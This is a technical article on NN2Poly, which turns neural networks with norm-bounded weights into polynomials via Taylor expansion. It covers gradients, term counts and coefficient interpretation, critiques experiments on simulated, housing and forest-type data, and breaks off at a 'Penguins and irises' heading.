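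A printout in the later paper on the nn2poly package shows roughly how small the signals can become. Morala and colleagues trained a bounded tanh network with five inputs and hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 neurons, then converted every neuron into a polynomial. For the first neuron in the second hidden layer, the printed constant term and coefficients of four inputs range in size from 0.0014 to 0.0069. If each neuron divided its norm evenly among its weights and bias, with random signs, the input coefficients would typically be about 0.02, so this neuron's signal is weaker than that. The neuron is also effectively linear, and its printed coefficients are the same before and after tanh, because tanh differs from a straight line by only about 0.01% at u = 0.02. Other neurons in the layer may carry more of the signal, since the network did learn its task.

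Without a bound, the size of the signals depends partly on which weights a training run happens to produce. Morala and colleagues' earlier paper, *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* (2021), studied unbounded networks with one hidden layer. In one tanh example, a large share of the pre-activations fell outside the range where the Taylor polynomial was accurate, though the outcome could vary between training runs on the same data. Networks with four hidden neurons gave slightly better polynomials than those with ten, which the researchers attribute to smaller weights.

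### Gradients

The bound also weakens the signals that training sends backwards. Let δ be the change in the loss per unit change in a neuron's pre-activation. Park, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-Coherent Strong Regularization for Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the standard equations for these error signals, which for a single weight are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}^{(l)}} = y_i^{(l-1)}\,\delta_j^{(l)}, \qquad \delta_i^{(l)} = g'\big(u_i^{(l)}\big)\sum_j w_{ij}^{(l+1)}\,\delta_j^{(l+1)}.$$

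The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the error signal at the neuron it feeds. The activation has passed through all the earlier layers and the error signal through all the later ones, so the gradient depends on the gain of every layer except the weight's own.

Take a network with three hidden layers in which the second and third each have a gain of 0.1 in both directions. Compared with a network whose gains are 1, and with the same output weights and output error, the gradients are:

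| Weights | Incoming activation | Error signal | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output layer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

When the activation function has a slope of at most 1, the bound also prevents the sum of the absolute error signals across a layer from growing as the signals pass back through the bounded layers. This is because each neuron in a bounded hidden layer distributes its error signal among its inputs using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

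A related theorem suggests that some shrinkage of the gradient is hard to avoid. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) considers networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activation functions are increasing, with slopes no greater than 1. It proves that if the gradient of such a network's output with respect to its input has an ℓ2 norm of 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. A nonlinear network of this kind must therefore have a gradient norm below 1 for some inputs. The theorem concerns spectral norms, so it does not apply directly to an ℓ1 bound on each neuron.

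The effect of a small gradient on the training step depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient 100 times smaller gives a step 100 times smaller. Adam, the optimiser in the NN2Poly experiments, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant reduction in gradient size has little effect on the step.

Park and colleagues show that a network can fail to learn when its weights keep shrinking. They trained VGG-16, a deep ReLU network for images, on CIFAR-100 with a squared penalty on the weights. At a penalty strength of 0.001, the network learned, and its gradients grew about a hundredfold within a few epochs. At 0.002, the gradients decayed exponentially and the training loss never fell. They attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which smaller weights produce much smaller gradients, so the penalty dominates each update and shrinks the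 weights again. A hard upper limit does not create this loop, because it stops acting once a neuron's norm is below the limit.

### Why the output layer needs to be free

The signal in the last hidden layer may be far smaller than the values the network has to predict. Suppose that 100 final activations each have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the targets have a standard deviation of 0.3. The output weights then need an ℓ1 norm far above 1 to match the scale of the targets. If the activations are independent, the weights need an ℓ2 norm of 30, or about 3 per weight if spread evenly. If the activations move together, an ℓ1 norm of 30 is enough, or 0.3 per weight.

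A cap of 1 on the output layer's norm would make some targets unreachable. In a tanh network with three bounded hidden layers, each activation in the last hidden layer can vary by at most tanh(tanh(tanh(1))), or 0.566, either side of its midpoint. An output neuron with a norm of 1 could cover a range of only 1.13, whatever its bias, while targets scaled to [−1, 1] cover a range of 2. In the package example from Morala and colleagues, the output neuron's norm is above 1 after training.

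Larger output weights also strengthen the error signals going back to the hidden layers, so gradients there can recover as the output layer grows. However, any error in the polynomial for a neuron in the final hidden layer reaches the prediction multiplied by that neuron's output weight.

### An ℓ2 bound instead

An ℓ2 bound of 1 interferes much less with typical signals. Glorot-initialised weights in a layer of 100 neurons already have an ℓ2 norm of about 1, so the bound barely changes the starting network. A neuron can spread its weight evenly over 100 inputs and still have a gain of 1, but its ℓ1 norm and pre-activation can then reach √100 = 10.

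Large pre-activations can occur even when the inputs are not aligned with the weights. For example, a neuron might have 100 equal weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and receive 100 independent inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1. Its pre-activation then has a standard deviation of 0.577 and falls outside ±1.571, the radius of convergence of tanh's Taylor series at 0, for about 0.65% of input vectors. A layer of 100 such neurons produces an average of about two out-of-range values for every three input vectors. Training can make these values more common by aligning the weights with the data. For data scaled to [−1, 1], Morala recommends the ℓ1 norm.

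deep-bottleneck's *Effect of weight renormalization on activity patterns* shows that tanh neurons can still saturate, reaching the flat parts of the curve, under some norm caps. After each epoch, the code rescaled any neuron whose weight norm exceeded 0.8, but the outputs in the higher layers still clustered at −1 and 1 towards the end of training. The write-up does not specify the norm, but it was almost certainly not an ℓ1 norm that included the bias, since that would have limited the outputs to about tanh(0.8), or 0.664.

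A looser bound may control the scale of activations well enough for purposes other than a Taylor expansion. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually rely on layer normalisation to reset this scale as activations pass through the network. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, 2025) reports training transformers of up to 145 million parameters without layer normalisation by constraining the norms of their weight matrices.

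## Converting a bounded network into a polynomial

When every pre-activation stays between −1 and 1, turning a network into a polynomial is mostly algebra. One replaces each activation function with the first few terms of its Taylor series, expands the powers and combines like terms. NN2Poly does this using only the trained weights and the names of the activation functions, without any data or fitting.

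The method grew out of a conjecture by Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues (2018), who argued informally in *Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets* that neural networks are a form of polynomial regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of powers and products of the variables. *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* gave an explicit formula for networks with one hidden layer, and NN2Poly extended it to any number of layers.

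### The formula for one hidden layer

Consider a network with p inputs, H hidden neurons in one layer and a single linear output:

$$z = v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, g\big(w_{0j} + w_{1j}x_1 + \dots + w_{pj}x_p\big).$$

Here w₀ⱼ is the bias of hidden neuron j, wᵢⱼ is its weight on input i, and vⱼ is the output's weight on that neuron. A Taylor expansion of g at 0, cut off at order q, turns each neuron into a sum of powers of its pre-activation. The multinomial theorem gives the number of times each product of variables appears when these powers are expanded.

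The order of a term is the sum of its exponents, so x₁²x₂ has order 3. For a term with exponents m₁, …, mₚ and order t, the coefficient is

$$\beta_{m_1,\dots,m_p} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j \sum_{n=t}^{q} \frac{g^{(n)}(0)}{(n-t)!\,m_1!\cdots m_p!}\; w_{0j}^{\,n-t}\, w_{1j}^{\,m_1}\cdots w_{pj}^{\,m_p}.$$

Each neuron's contribution to the coefficient contains the product of its weights, each raised to the exponent of its variable. Powers n of the pre-activation above t also contribute, because the bias can supply the remaining n − t factors. The derivatives of g at 0 and the factorials scale the contribution from each power, and the output weight scales the neuron's total. The coefficient is the sum of these totals over all the neurons. The constant term also includes v₀.

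As q increases, the sum of the bias's contributions approaches the t-th derivative of g at the neuron's bias, because the norm bound keeps the bias within the radius of convergence. The coefficients therefore approach those of a Taylor expansion of the whole network at the point where every input is zero. For data scaled to [−1, 1], that point is the middle of each variable's range. The coefficient of x₁ approaches the network's slope in x₁ at that point, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ approaches the rate at which this slope changes with x₂.

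### One neuron multiplied out

Take the earlier example neuron without its zero weight, leaving a bias of 0.2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and let its activation function be tanh. Its pre-activation is u = 0.2 + 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂, and to third order tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3. Multiplying out the cube and collecting terms gives ten coefficients:

| Term | From u | From −u³/3 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
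| constant | 0.2 | −0.0027 | 0.1973 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | −0.0200 | 0.4800 |
| x₂ | −0.3 | 0.0120 | −0.2880 |
| x₁² | 0 | −0.0500 | −0.0500 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 |
| x₂² | 0 | −0.0180 | −0.0180 |
| x₁³ | 0 | −0.0417 | −0.0417 |
| x₁²x₂ | 0 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 |
| x₁x₂² | 0 | −0.0450 | −0.0450 |
| x₂³ | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |

The formula gives the same numbers. For x₁x₂, the order t is 2. The second derivative of tanh at 0 is zero and the third is −2, so only the third-derivative term contributes, giving −2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.06.

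The cubic polynomial is accurate near the middle of the data. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 it gives 0.2910, and the neuron's output is 0.2913. It is least accurate at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the pre-activation reaches its limit and the error is roughly 0.1.

All three second-order terms vanish when the bias is zero, because the Taylor series of tanh around zero has only odd powers. A network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons can therefore represent an interaction such as x₁x₂ only if some of those neurons have nonzero biases.

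The bias is also why a high Taylor order can help even when only a few low-order terms are needed. The fifth-order term of tanh changes the x₁x₂ coefficient from 0.0600 to 0.0568, and the seventh-order term changes it to 0.0569. Higher orders leave it unchanged to four decimal places. According to R Documentation's *Obtain polynomial representation*, the nn2poly package expands each activation function to order 8 by default but keeps only terms up to order 2 in the final polynomial.

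### Adding layers

In a deeper network, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which the method has already converted into polynomials. NN2Poly therefore works forwards through the network:

1. Write each first-layer pre-activation as a polynomial of order 1 in the original variables.
2. Substitute that polynomial into the Taylor expansion of the activation function, multiply out the powers and collect terms.
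3. Form each pre-activation in the next layer by multiplying the resulting polynomials by the neuron's weights, adding them together and adding the bias.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to the output.

A linear output needs no further expansion. For a classifier, Morala and colleagues stop just before the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, and obtain one polynomial per class. The package can also return the polynomials for all hidden neurons, so a user can see how a feature builds up from layer to layer. The package supports tanh, sigmoid and softplus, and in their paper on it, Morala and colleagues say it could handle other differentiable functions, but not ReLU.

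Substituting a polynomial into a Taylor series is harder than substituting a weighted sum, because the same term can now arise in many ways. If the incoming polynomial has coefficients βₖ, each coefficient of the outgoing polynomial is

$$\beta^{\text{out}} = \sum_{n=0}^{q} \frac{g^{(n)}(0)}{n!} \sum_{(n_1, n_2, \dots)} \frac{n!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots} \prod_k \beta_k^{\,n_k}.$$

The number nₖ counts how many times a product uses incoming term k, and these counts add up to n. The inner sum covers every choice of n incoming terms whose product contains exactly the right variables. For example, suppose the incoming polynomial has a constant c₀, linear coefficients c₁ and c₂, and an interaction coefficient c₁₂. With tanh expanded to third order, the outgoing coefficient of x₁x₂ is

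$$c_{12} - c_0^2\,c_{12} - 2c_0c_1c_2.$$

The first two parts come from the existing interaction, and the last part is a new interaction made from the two linear terms. If a second-layer neuron has a weight of 1 on the neuron in the table and no bias, its x₁x₂ coefficient is 0.112, almost twice the original 0.060, and about half of the 0.112 comes from the new interaction.

### The number of terms

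The order of the polynomial multiplies at each layer. With third-order expansions and four hidden layers, it reaches 3⁴ = 81. With p variables, a polynomial of order Q has

$$\binom{p+Q}{Q}$$

possible terms, including the constant. At order 81, three variables already give 95,284 terms, and ten give about 6.4 trillion. Even low orders can produce long polynomials:

| Variables | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
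|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 | 14 | 105 | 560 |
| 54 | 55 | 1,540 | 29,260 |

NN2Poly therefore caps the total order and discards higher-order terms at every layer. Morala and colleagues argue that this should introduce little error if the relationships in the data are simple. A network trained on quadratic data should end up close to a quadratic function, so most coefficients in its 81st-order polynomial should be near zero.

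Discarding terms early does not change the coefficients that remain. Multiplying two terms never lowers their order, so a fourth-order term from one layer cannot contribute to a third-order term in a later one. Raising the cap from 2 to 3 therefore adds third-order terms and leaves the others unchanged. In ordinary polynomial regression, by contrast, adding cubic terms changes the fitted linear and quadratic coefficients.

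The remaining computational problem is to find every product that yields a given term. Morala and colleagues treat the term as a multiset, a collection in which items can repeat, so x₁²x₂x₃ becomes {1, 1, 2, 3}. Each way of splitting the multiset into groups corresponds to one way of building the term. For instance, the split {1, 2}, {1, 3} means multiplying the incoming x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ terms. This example has 11 splits, and the number rises quickly with the term's order. The constant can also appear in any of these products, since it adds no variables.

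Many terms share the same pattern of splits. For example, x₃²x₂x₅ and x₁²x₂x₃ each have one variable that appears twice and two that appear once, so relabelling the variables turns the splits of one into the splits of the other. With a cap of 3, only six patterns exist apart from the constant: x₁, x₁², x₁x₂, x₁³, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. The program has to find the splits only for these six, even with 54 variables. It still has to compute up to 29,260 coefficients for each hidden neuron, or almost nine million for three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

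A polynomial can also have more coefficients than the original network has parameters. Morala and colleagues suggest that the conversion could greatly reduce the number of parameters, and it does for a network with few input variables. However, the network they trained to predict forest types has 54 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and seven outputs, for a total of 26,407 weights and biases. Its seven polynomials have 385 coefficients in total at order 1, 10,780 at order 2 and 204,820 at order 3.

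### Why the bound on each layer is not enough

The norm bound limits the error from each activation function, but it does not guarantee that a capped polynomial for the whole network is accurate, or that raising the cap makes it more accurate. The calculation below does not come from the NN2Poly papers, so readers may want to recheck it.

Take the simplest possible deep network, with one input, three hidden layers of one tanh neuron each, weights of 1 and no biases. It computes

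$$f(x) = \tanh(\tanh(\tanh(x))).$$

Each neuron has an ℓ1 norm of exactly 1, and for inputs between −1 and 1 no pre-activation exceeds 1. Each tanh subtracts a third of a cube, so the series for the whole network begins

$$f(x) = x - x^3 + \tfrac{7}{5}x^5 - \tfrac{667}{315}x^7 + \dots$$

The coefficients grow instead of shrinking, and the effect on the approximation is large:

| x | f(x) | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 7 |
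|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.419 | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.400 | −0.717 |

The cubic has a smaller error than the straight line up to about x = 0.87. At x = 0.5, each added term brings the polynomial closer to the network. At x = 1, the cubic gives 0 while the network outputs 0.566, and later terms increase the error further.

The cause is the radius of convergence of the combined function, which is much smaller than that of a single tanh. For an imaginary input iy, tanh returns i tan(y), so the signal grows from layer to layer instead of shrinking. An input of 0.787i becomes about 1.004i after the first neuron and 1.571i after the second. The third neuron then receives iπ/2, where tanh is infinite. The radius is therefore

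$$\arctan(\arctan(\pi/2)) \approx 0.787.$$

No complex input closer to zero can cause this, because |tanh(z)| ≤ tan(|z|) when |z| < π/2. The same inequality shows that no bias-free tanh network with the same depth and norm bound can have a smaller radius. A chain of two neurons has a radius of 1.004, just enough to cover data scaled to [−1, 1]. The radius falls to 0.667 with four neurons and 0.489 with seven.

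Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, uses the same principle to study how far a training step can go before a Taylor approximation of the loss becomes unreliable. Because the loss depends on the activation functions, a singularity in any neuron can limit the convergence of its series. Sao notes that contributions from different neurons may cancel, which would make the true radius larger. Sao also notes that exact GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, has no singularities at any finite distance. A network built from it would have an infinite radius of convergence, although a polynomial capped at order 3 could still approximate it poorly.

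In the three-neuron chain, most of the error comes from the cap. Replacing each tanh with u − u³/3 and keeping every term gives a polynomial of order 27, whose value at x = 1 is 0.507. Expanding each tanh to order 7 instead gives a polynomial of order 343, whose value at x = 1 is 0.559, close to the true value of 0.566.

The norm bound guarantees a limit on the error of these uncapped polynomials. For pre-activations between −1 and 1, the cubic approximation of tanh is off by at most 0.095. A neuron with an ℓ1 norm of at most 1 cannot amplify the errors in its inputs, and neither can tanh, whose slope is at most 1, so the total error grows by at most 0.095 per layer, or 0.285 after three layers. The seventh-order expansion adds at most 0.016 per layer. Capping the total order removes this guarantee, but with dozens of variables the uncapped polynomial would be far too large to compute.

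The chain is an extreme case because it passes the whole signal through every layer. In practice, the norm bound usually makes signals much weaker. If the weights in the chain are 0.5 instead of 1, the radius of convergence rises to about 2.39. At x = 1, the network then outputs 0.1130, while the cubic gives 0.1113 and the straight line gives 0.1250. The accuracy of a capped polynomial therefore depends on how the trained network uses its weights, which cannot be determined from the norm alone.

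NN2Poly does not return an error bound, so one has to check the polynomial against the network's predictions. *AMITE* (Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj, 2020) shows how a conversion could include such a bound. It uses Taylor models, which pair each polynomial with an interval guaranteed to contain its error and update that interval whenever polynomials are added, multiplied or substituted into one another. It also replaces the Taylor coefficients of tanh with modified ones, so that the user can choose the range over which the approximation should work.

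Other methods avoid Taylor series. The Taylor series for the derivative of tanh has a radius of convergence of only π/2, so *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) uses Chebyshev polynomials, which can approximate a function over a whole interval. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for approximating whole networks.

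### Reading the coefficients

A coefficient describes the network most reliably near the middle of the data. In the chain with weights of 1, the coefficient of x is 1, which is the correct slope at x = 0. But increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 0.566, so using the coefficient to predict that change would overestimate it by 77%.

If the polynomial also matches the network's predictions across the data, one can read it in much the same way as a regression equation. Suppose that it has order 2. The slope in x₁ is then

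$$\beta_1 + 2\beta_{11}x_1 + \beta_{12}x_2 + \dots + \beta_{1p}x_p.$$

The coefficient β₁ is the effect of x₁ only when the other terms in this sum are zero or cancel out. β₁₂ is how much the effect of x₁ changes when x₂ increases by one unit. This is useful because many common methods for explaining networks assign importance to single variables and leave out interactions.

The size of a coefficient depends on the scale of the variables. In 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃, which Morala and colleagues used to generate some of their simulated data, x₁ has the larger coefficient. If every variable runs from −3 to 3, dividing each by 3 to scale it to [−1, 1] turns the formula into 12x₁ − 27x₂x₃, where the interaction has the larger coefficient. Shifting a variable can also add terms. If x₂ and x₃ run from −2.5 to 3.5, the scaled formula has separate terms for x₂ and x₃, although neither appears alone in the original.

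Even on a common scale, coefficients of different orders are not directly comparable. Products of numbers between −1 and 1 tend to be small, so, as Morala notes, an interaction usually needs a larger coefficient to matter as much as a single variable. For independent variables spread evenly over [−1, 1], x₁x₂x₃ has a third of the standard deviation of x₁, so its coefficient would have to be three times as large to produce the same variation in the output.

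A large coefficient can also be a side effect of the approximation. Morala's introduction to the package gives an example, a small unbounded tanh network trained on data generated by the same formula. The two largest coefficients in its polynomial, −2.32 for x₂x₃ and 0.75 for x₁, belong to terms in that formula, but the third largest, 0.58 for x₁x₂², belongs to a term that is not in it. Morala attributes such third-order terms to the uncontrolled Taylor expansions.

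Networks that predict equally well can also convert to polynomials with different coefficients. *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* reports training four small softplus networks on the same quadratic data, changing only the random seed. All four had acceptable accuracy, but their polynomials differed and were very far from the true formula, which an ordinary polynomial regression recovered much better. The four polynomials behaved similarly within the range of the data but diverged completely outside it.

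Part of the discrepancy probably comes from converting the coefficients back to the original units. The simulated variables had a standard deviation of 1 and means anywhere between −10 and 10. In those units, the coefficients describe the polynomial around zero, which could be many standard deviations from any training example. Small differences between the networks can become very large at that distance.

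Correlated variables cause a similar problem even within the range of the data. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, then 2x₁ − x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ give identical predictions on the data, yet the coefficient of x₂ is negative in the first and positive in the second. Each polynomial may be perfectly faithful to the network it came from. They differ only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the data contain none. The same applies to x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², which are all equal when the two variables are. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, the data distinguish these cases only weakly, so the coefficients may depend heavily on the training run.

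Categorical variables produce exact versions of this problem. In the forest-type data, 44 of the 54 variables are yes-or-no columns, which scaling turns into −1 and 1. The square of such a variable is always 1, so its coefficient is interchangeable with the constant, and the cube is the same as the variable itself. Four of the columns record which wilderness area a plot belongs to. One of them is always 1 and the other three are −1, so they add up to −2. Adding 5 to all four coefficients and 10 to the constant would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. The sign of a single coefficient in this group means little unless one compares the coefficient with the other three.

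In classification, coefficients must also be compared between classes. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the classes' coefficients affect the prediction. Morala and colleagues found that elevation had a negative coefficient in the polynomial for aspen forest. Because aspen is typical of high plains and mountains, they concluded that the network had not learned this class properly. This conclusion is reasonable because the network never predicted aspen, but the sign alone does not establish it. If the coefficient were −0.5 for aspen and −1 for every other forest type, higher elevation would make aspen more likely.

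When a polynomial has thousands of terms, looking at the largest coefficients can miss most of what it computes. Suppose ten terms have coefficients of 0.05, another 29,250 have coefficients of 0.001, and all the terms vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 before they are multiplied by their coefficients. The ten large terms together contribute a standard deviation of 0.158 to the output and the small ones 0.171, so a chart of the ten largest coefficients would leave out more than half the variance.

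## Experiments on how well the polynomial matches and how well the network learns

The polynomial's coefficients are useful only if the polynomial reproduces the network and the network has learned something about the data. Experiments with NN2Poly covered simulated data, house prices, forest types and two small classification problems. The polynomial usually matched networks with bounded weights closely. The networks' performance varied much more, and some of the closest matches came from networks that had learned very little.

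### The same network with and without the bound

In their paired comparison of networks trained on 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ with and without the ℓ1 bound, Morala and colleagues also converted each network into a polynomial of order 3 and plotted the polynomial's predictions against the network's. The two sets of predictions matched closely with the bound but not without it. The paper presents these results as scatter plots, without error figures.

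A network has to learn the interaction to do well on this task. The three variables are independent and each have variance 1, so 4x₁ contributes 16 to the variance and 3x₂x₃ contributes 9. A linear model can therefore explain at most about 64% of the variance. Morala repeats the comparison in the package's documentation and describes both networks' predictions as accurate. This is good evidence for the method, because the polynomial matches a bounded network that has learned a nonlinear relationship.

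The bounded network needed more training. The NN2Poly paper says only that it learned more slowly, but the code in the documentation shows how long Morala trained each network:

| Library | Epochs without the bound | Epochs with the bound | Weight updates without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 150 | 700 | 900 and 4,200 |
| torch | 50 | 700 | 300 and 4,200 |

The bounded network trained for 4.7 times as long in one case and 14 times as long in the other. These ratios do not measure how much the bound slows learning, because Morala chose the training lengths in advance. To measure the slowdown, one would have to record when each network first reached the same error on held-out data.

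The plots in the torch half of the documentation should also compare each torch network with its polynomial, but they mistakenly use the predictions of the earlier Keras network because two variable names differ only in capitalization. Only the Keras plots therefore test fidelity properly.

In a second example in their paper on the package, Morala and colleagues used data from 2 − 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ + 3x₄, with a fifth variable that has no effect. The interaction accounts for about 66% of the variance. They trained a bounded tanh network with three hidden layers for 900 epochs. The error stayed almost flat for the first 200 epochs, or about 1,200 weight updates, and then fell. On the test data, the third-order polynomial's predictions were almost equal to the network's.

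The polynomial had a large positive coefficient for x₂x₃ and smaller coefficients with the correct signs for x₁ and x₄. Its ten largest coefficients also included those of third-order terms such as x₂x₃x₄ and x₂x₃², which are not in the formula. The researchers think the network had learned spurious relationships. These terms could also appear because a network can only approximate a product using tanh curves.

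To see how much the results depend on the training run, Morala and colleagues trained ten bounded networks on the data from the paired comparison and averaged their coefficients. The terms in the true formula, x₂x₃ and x₁, had the two largest averages. They did not do the same with unbounded networks.

### Depth and activation functions

The largest simulation in the NN2Poly paper covers networks with one, three, five and seven hidden layers, 50 or 100 neurons per layer, and tanh, softplus or sigmoid activations. Morala and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind, 480 in total, all with the ℓ1 bound. Each run used 500 examples from a random second-order polynomial in five variables, with values spread evenly between −10 and 10. They expanded each activation function to order 8 and capped the final polynomial at order 3.

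| Activation | Match between polynomial and network | Network's fit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | low error, rising with depth | satisfactory |
| softplus | lower error, falling with depth | poor |
| sigmoid | lower error, falling with depth | poor |

The softplus and sigmoid networks had the most faithful polynomials but did not learn the task satisfactorily. The polynomials' error was low partly because of how the researchers measured it. If a network's predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.01, a constant polynomial equal to their mean has a mean squared error of just 0.0001, even though it captures none of the variation. Dividing the error by the variance of the network's predictions would avoid this problem, because such a constant would then score 1 for any network.

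Very weak signals would explain the sigmoid results. In the seventh hidden layer of a bounded sigmoid network, a neuron's output always stays within 0.00006 of its midpoint. An output neuron would need weights with an ℓ1 norm of about 18,000 to cover targets between −1 and 1. If training never produces such weights, the network gives nearly the same prediction for every input, and any reasonable conversion will match it.

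The task made this failure easy to see. With variables between −10 and 10, products and squares vary far more than single variables, so linear terms could account for only a few per cent of the variance, and a network that stayed close to linear would fit very badly. On data with strong linear effects, the same network might appear to have learned reasonably well.

The simulation does not show whether the bound caused the poor fit, because it includes no unbounded softplus or sigmoid networks. As depth increased, the match became less consistent for these two activations but slightly more consistent for tanh. Morala and colleagues suggest that this is because tanh, unlike the other two, is symmetric around zero, where the Taylor expansion is centred.

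### House prices

The Boston Housing data describe 506 areas with 13 variables, such as the crime rate and the average number of rooms, and the task is to predict the median house price. Morala and colleagues trained ten bounded tanh networks on 404 areas and kept 102 for testing. They show one network's predictions and say the other nine networks performed similarly. They also report that the third-order polynomial for the network shown matched it closely.

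Each polynomial has 560 coefficients, more than the number of training examples. The researchers averaged each coefficient over the ten networks and plotted the 20 largest averages with their standard deviations. The four most important terms were single variables:

| Variable | Sign |
|---|---|
| Share of the population with lower status | negative |
| Average number of rooms | positive |
| Crime rate | negative |
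| Distance to employment centres | negative |

The share of homes built before 1940 did not appear among the top 20. Morala and colleagues consider these results consistent with expectations about house prices. This is a weak test because nobody knows the true formula and several different sets of coefficients could seem plausible.

Averaging can also make the coefficients look more stable than they are. If a coefficient is 1 in five networks and −1 in the other five, its average is zero and it disappears from the chart, although it matters in every network. A list of the terms that changed sign between runs would have been useful. The standard deviations reflect only differences between training runs, so they are not confidence intervals for the variables' effects on house prices. Estimating such intervals would require training on different samples of areas.

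The paper does not compare the networks with an ordinary linear regression. Since the four leading terms are all linear, such a comparison would show whether the networks and their hundreds of interaction terms improved the predictions.

### Forest types

The Covertype data can test whether a network does more than a linear model. They cover 581,012 plots of land in Colorado, each 30 metres square, and the task is to predict which of seven forest types grows on each plot. Morala and colleagues trained one tanh network on 80% of the plots. It classified 71.7% of the test plots correctly, which they compare with 70.6% for a simple neural network in a 1999 paper by Blackard and Dean. Always guessing lodgepole pine, the most common type, would have scored 48.7%.

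The table shows how often the network recognised each type, calculated from the counts in the paper, and the mean squared error between the scores from the polynomial and the network:

| Forest type | Test plots | Recognised by network | Error, order 1 | Error, order 2 | Error, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce/fir | 42,406 | 72.9% | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0501 |
| Lodgepole pine | 56,540 | 78.4% | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
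| Ponderosa pine | 7,147 | 73.8% | 0.0217 | 0.0208 | 0.2369 |
| Cottonwood/willow | 562 | 33.6% | 0.0430 | 0.0406 | 0.4186 |
| Aspen | 1,960 | 0% | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| Douglas-fir | 3,535 | 31.0% | 0.0139 | 0.0133 | 0.1453 |
| Krummholz | 4,052 | 36.5% | 0.0186 | 0.0181 | 0.2249 |

The first-order polynomials, with 55 terms per class, predicted the same forest type as the network on 99.34% of the test plots, and the second-order polynomials matched it equally often. The third-order polynomials matched it on only 95.3%, and their squared error was about ten times as large for every type except lodgepole pine.

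#### Why the third-order polynomial was worse

Morala and colleagues explain that a higher Taylor order can widen the range in which the approximation is accurate, but makes the error grow faster outside that range. That faster growth cannot have affected individual neurons if the network obeyed the norm bound, because the bound keeps every hidden pre-activation inside the range.

The explanation could still apply to the combined polynomial. In the chain of three tanh neurons from the previous section, every pre-activation stays in the safe range, yet at x = 1 the cubic is less accurate than the straight line. Covertype data are also far from the point where the expansion is most accurate. The 44 yes-or-no variables, 40 of which are for soil type, are never 0 after scaling, because 0 is halfway between no and yes.

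However, adding the cubic term in the chain increases the squared error at x = 1 by a factor of only 1.7, so a tenfold increase must have a further cause. Perhaps the linear approximation's errors for different neurons largely cancelled in the output, while the cubic approximation's did not.

It is also unclear whether this network was bounded, because the paper mentions the bound for the Boston networks but not for this one. If it was not bounded, some neurons may have left the safe range, and the researchers' explanation would need no change. But the network's nearly linear behaviour suggests that it was bounded.

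To help locate the problem, one could replace each tanh in the trained network with its Taylor polynomial and run the network on the test data, without multiplying everything out into a single polynomial. If the predictions still matched those of the original network, the problem would lie in capping the order of the combined polynomial.

#### Was the network more than a linear model?

A first-order polynomial for each class, followed by softmax, has the same form as multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear model for choosing between several classes. The paper's results therefore already include a linear classifier, although its coefficients come from the network instead of being fitted to the data.

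This linear classifier disagreed with the network on 764 of 116,202 test plots. Even if the network was right and the linear classifier wrong on all 764, the linear classifier's accuracy would be 71.0%. The network's nonlinearity therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and may have made no difference or reduced accuracy.

Other networks have done far better on this dataset. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) reports accuracies between 95.0% and 96.6% for three kinds of neural network. Two reached 96.6%, including SNN, a plain feed-forward network whose activation function helps keep signals at a stable scale. The experiments may have split the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

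The Covertype network therefore missed most of the nonlinear structure in the data. The 99.3% agreement shows that NN2Poly can convert a nearly linear network accurately, which is an easy case. Fitting a logistic regression directly would probably have produced a readable model with the same accuracy.

These results do not prove that the bound limited what the network learned, because Morala and colleagues did not train an unbounded network with the same layers on these data. They do not report how long they trained the bounded network, and a short training run could also have left it nearly linear.

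The polynomials helped the researchers examine what the network had learned. The largest coefficient for spruce/fir was for elevation and was positive, which fits a forest that grows high in the mountains. Lodgepole pine was the only forest type without elevation among its ten largest coefficients, which the researchers connect with the wide range of altitudes at which it grows. This second conclusion is less secure, because adding the same number to the elevation coefficients of all seven forest types could put elevation on lodgepole pine's list without changing any prediction.

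### Penguins and irises

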